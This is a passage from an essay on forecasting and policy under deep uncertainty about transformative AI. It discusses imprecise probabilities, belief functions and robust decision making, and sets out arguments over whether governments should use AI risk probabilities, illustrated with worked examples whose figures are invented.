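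A forecaster who ends up with bounds of 10% and 76% could report those. The theory of imprecise probability formalizes this by representing a person's opinion as a set of probabilities instead of one. On one common interpretation, someone with this range would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035, and would sell one for 76 cents or more. At prices in between, they would do neither.

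One objection is that such ranges are often too wide to guide a choice. The government considering a $40 million preparation would prepare if the probability were 76% but not if it were 10%, so it needs a further rule to decide. A rule that minimises the worst expected loss favours preparing, because doing nothing could mean an expected loss of $76 million. A rule that looks at the best case favours doing nothing, with an expected loss of only $10 million. The government must then choose a rule instead of a probability, and that choice is just as open to dispute.

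Defenders reply that a wide range is appropriate when the evidence is weak, and that choosing a single number would only hide the arbitrary step. They can add that wide ranges sometimes shrink. In Davidson's framework, someone who allowed any first-trial probability from 0 to 1/2 would have started in 1956 with a range of 0% to 91% for the chance of AGI within ten years. After 70 years of failure, the range for the next ten years is 0% to 12%. The lower end is still 0% because an estimate that starts at 0 stays there after any number of failures.

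The stranger objection is that learning something can widen a range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose your probability that a company has secretly automated its research is anywhere from 10% to 90%. An insider who knows the truth tosses a fair coin out of your sight, so your probability of heads is exactly 50%. She then says only whether the coin "matches" the truth, which it does if it landed heads and the company has automated its research, or tails and the company hasn't. If she reports a match, heads would mean the company has automated its research, so your probability of heads becomes 10% to 90%. The range is the same if she reports no match, because heads would then mean the company hasn't.

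You knew beforehand that either answer would widen the range, so it seems you should have widened it already, or paid the insider to keep quiet. The usual reply is that her answer links the coin to a question you know little about, so your opinion of the coin should become as vague as your opinion of the company. Someone who gave the automation a single probability of 50% would still say 50% for heads, but only by treating ignorance about the company as if it were knowledge that a coin is fair. This seems a reasonable defence of the range as a description of evidence, but the problem remains for someone who has to bet on the coin.

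*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a related proposal that separates evidence from ignorance. It uses the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The sides you have seen suggest a 1/3 chance of rolling a star. But you can be sure of only one starred side in six, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6.

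Lohn applies this to forecasts of AI catastrophe by dividing an opinion into certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Our invented 30% for transformative AI by the end of 2035 could come from 0.3, 0.7 and no ignorance, with a Plausibility of 30%, or from 0.03, 0.07 and 0.9, with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 93%. A policymaker would want to know which the forecaster meant.

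The method's weak point is combining experts' estimates. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If each treats the rest as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If each instead assigns the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming, and says that experts may find Belief no easier to estimate accurately than probability. So the method is better for finding out what experts mean than for producing a final number.

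### Testing policies instead of forecasts

Robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed, starts with a list of policy options. An analyst runs a model under many combinations of settings. Unlike an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, the method doesn't require people to agree on how likely each combination is. The analyst then looks for the combinations in which each policy does badly, revises the policy to deal with them, and tests it again.

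Suppose the government has a third option besides preparing now and waiting. It can spend $10 million on monitoring, then another $40 million on preparation only if it gets a warning in time. For simplicity, assume there are no false alarms. The table gives the expected cost of each policy, including harm, in millions of dollars.

| Chance of arrival by the end of 2035 (illustration) | Wait | Prepare now | Monitor, with warning in 80% of arrivals | Monitor, with warning in 40% of arrivals |
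|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 15 | 18 |
| 30% | 30 | 40 | 26 | 33 |
| 76% | 76 | 40 | 50 | 68 |

If warnings usually come, monitoring is at most about $10 million worse than the best alternative for any probability of arrival from 10% to 76%. Waiting can be $36 million worse, and preparing now $30 million worse. Monitoring does poorly when arrival is likely and warnings are rare. If warnings come in only 40% of cases and the chance of arrival is above about 66%, monitoring costs at least $20 million more than preparing now. The government should therefore find out how often it would be warned, which may be easier than working out when transformative AI will arrive.

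The analyst still has to decide which settings to test. If nobody thinks of a way that monitoring could fail, it will look more robust than it is. Choosing a robust option can also mean giving up a better result in some settings. For example, waiting does slightly better at a 30% chance of arrival with warnings in 40% of cases.

In a report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for early AGI the same way. They separate investments that are useful on any timeline, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems, from those that depend on when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI comes soon, and a wait-and-see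 approach to jobs only if it doesn't.

They also time each response to the evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, even before anyone deploys those systems. Governments can wait for visible effects on employment before helping workers, but they should set up retraining and benefit programs beforehand because that takes years. One suggested trigger for reassessing plans is AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues warn against making such triggers automatic, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without policy changing much.

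Preparing early has drawbacks, and Sarma and colleagues give them some weight. Rules written too soon can protect large firms from smaller rivals and discourage research, and nobody will ever be able to count the research that didn't happen. On the shortest timelines, though, many of the institutions they propose would not be ready in time.

In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that plans should cover the whole range of possible dates, and that uncertainty doesn't justify picking a favourite. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because experts find that credible too. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until transformative AI is almost here. Ord recommends that governments give extra weight to early arrival, when the world would be least prepared.

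But he worries that people already working on AI risk may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an impact and that transformative AI has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Founding a research field or training students also takes years, and can yield many times the effort put in if there is time.

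The book calculation holds up under worst-case bounds. If Ord had overlooked a factor with a 10% chance of occurring, his 20% would become between 18% and 28%, and the book would still keep at least 72% of its value. The conclusion is more sensitive to his starting forecast. Someone who expects transformative AI within five years with 70% probability would give the book only 30% of its value, and might reasonably write something shorter.

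Engineers in dangerous industries also don't rely on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine risk estimates with fixed requirements for preventing unacceptable events. They recommend the same mixture for AI. Fixed guarantees are hard to give for AI, however, because developers train AI systems instead of designing each part, and can't yet explain in detail why a system behaves as it does.

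### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by using similar past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases. Theory works for asteroids because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government.

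That leaves judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. A good track record can't settle who is right, because scoring barely penalizes people who overestimate rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

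This argument is much weaker for probabilities near 30%. If independent events each have a true probability of 30%, a forecaster who says 30% needs only about 60 events to have a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, provided that the outcome is clear. The probability of transformative AI isn't tiny, but the event can happen only once, has few good precedents and lacks a sharp definition.

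Their political argument doesn't depend on scoring. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that limits AI development must be able to explain the risk estimate behind the policy. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible.

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to a later article in which Narayanan and Kapoor separate "speculative" risks, such as misaligned AI, from risks such as nuclear war. It points out that estimates of ordinary risks also depend on judgement, since the middle half of forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at between 16% and 40%. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor's position to that of some people in early 2020 who dismissed a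 coronavirus pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. It argues that being very uncertain whether something is safe is no reason to act as if it were, and adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, which nobody can model precisely either.

The pandemic is a hand-picked example, as the reply partly acknowledges by mentioning the harmless comet scare of 1910. But the logic holds, because a government that does nothing when it can't estimate a risk has acted as though the risk were below some threshold. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on the original essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. He asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would *increase* the risk if the probabilities are so unreliable. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should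 also help if it is high.

Another reader of AI as Normal Technology raised the familiar problem, for both sides, that a probability alone doesn't show what a policy would change. If everyone expected engineers to divert any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk of an impact would be near zero, but the engineers would still be needed. We can at least calculate the asteroid risk if nobody acts, but it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

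Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI disaster would do $10 trillion of harm. A reporting rule costs $100 million and reduces the disaster's probability by a relative 1%, so it is worthwhile if that probability is above 0.1%. A licensing scheme costs $20 billion and reduces the probability by a relative 5%, so it is worthwhile above 4%. If credible estimates of the risk run from 0.4% to 12%, people who disagree about the risk can agree on the reporting rule but not on the licensing scheme.

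However, the 1% and the 5% are causal weights that nobody has measured. If the reporting rule lowered the probability by only 0.1% of its value, the rule would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 1%, and the agreement would disappear.
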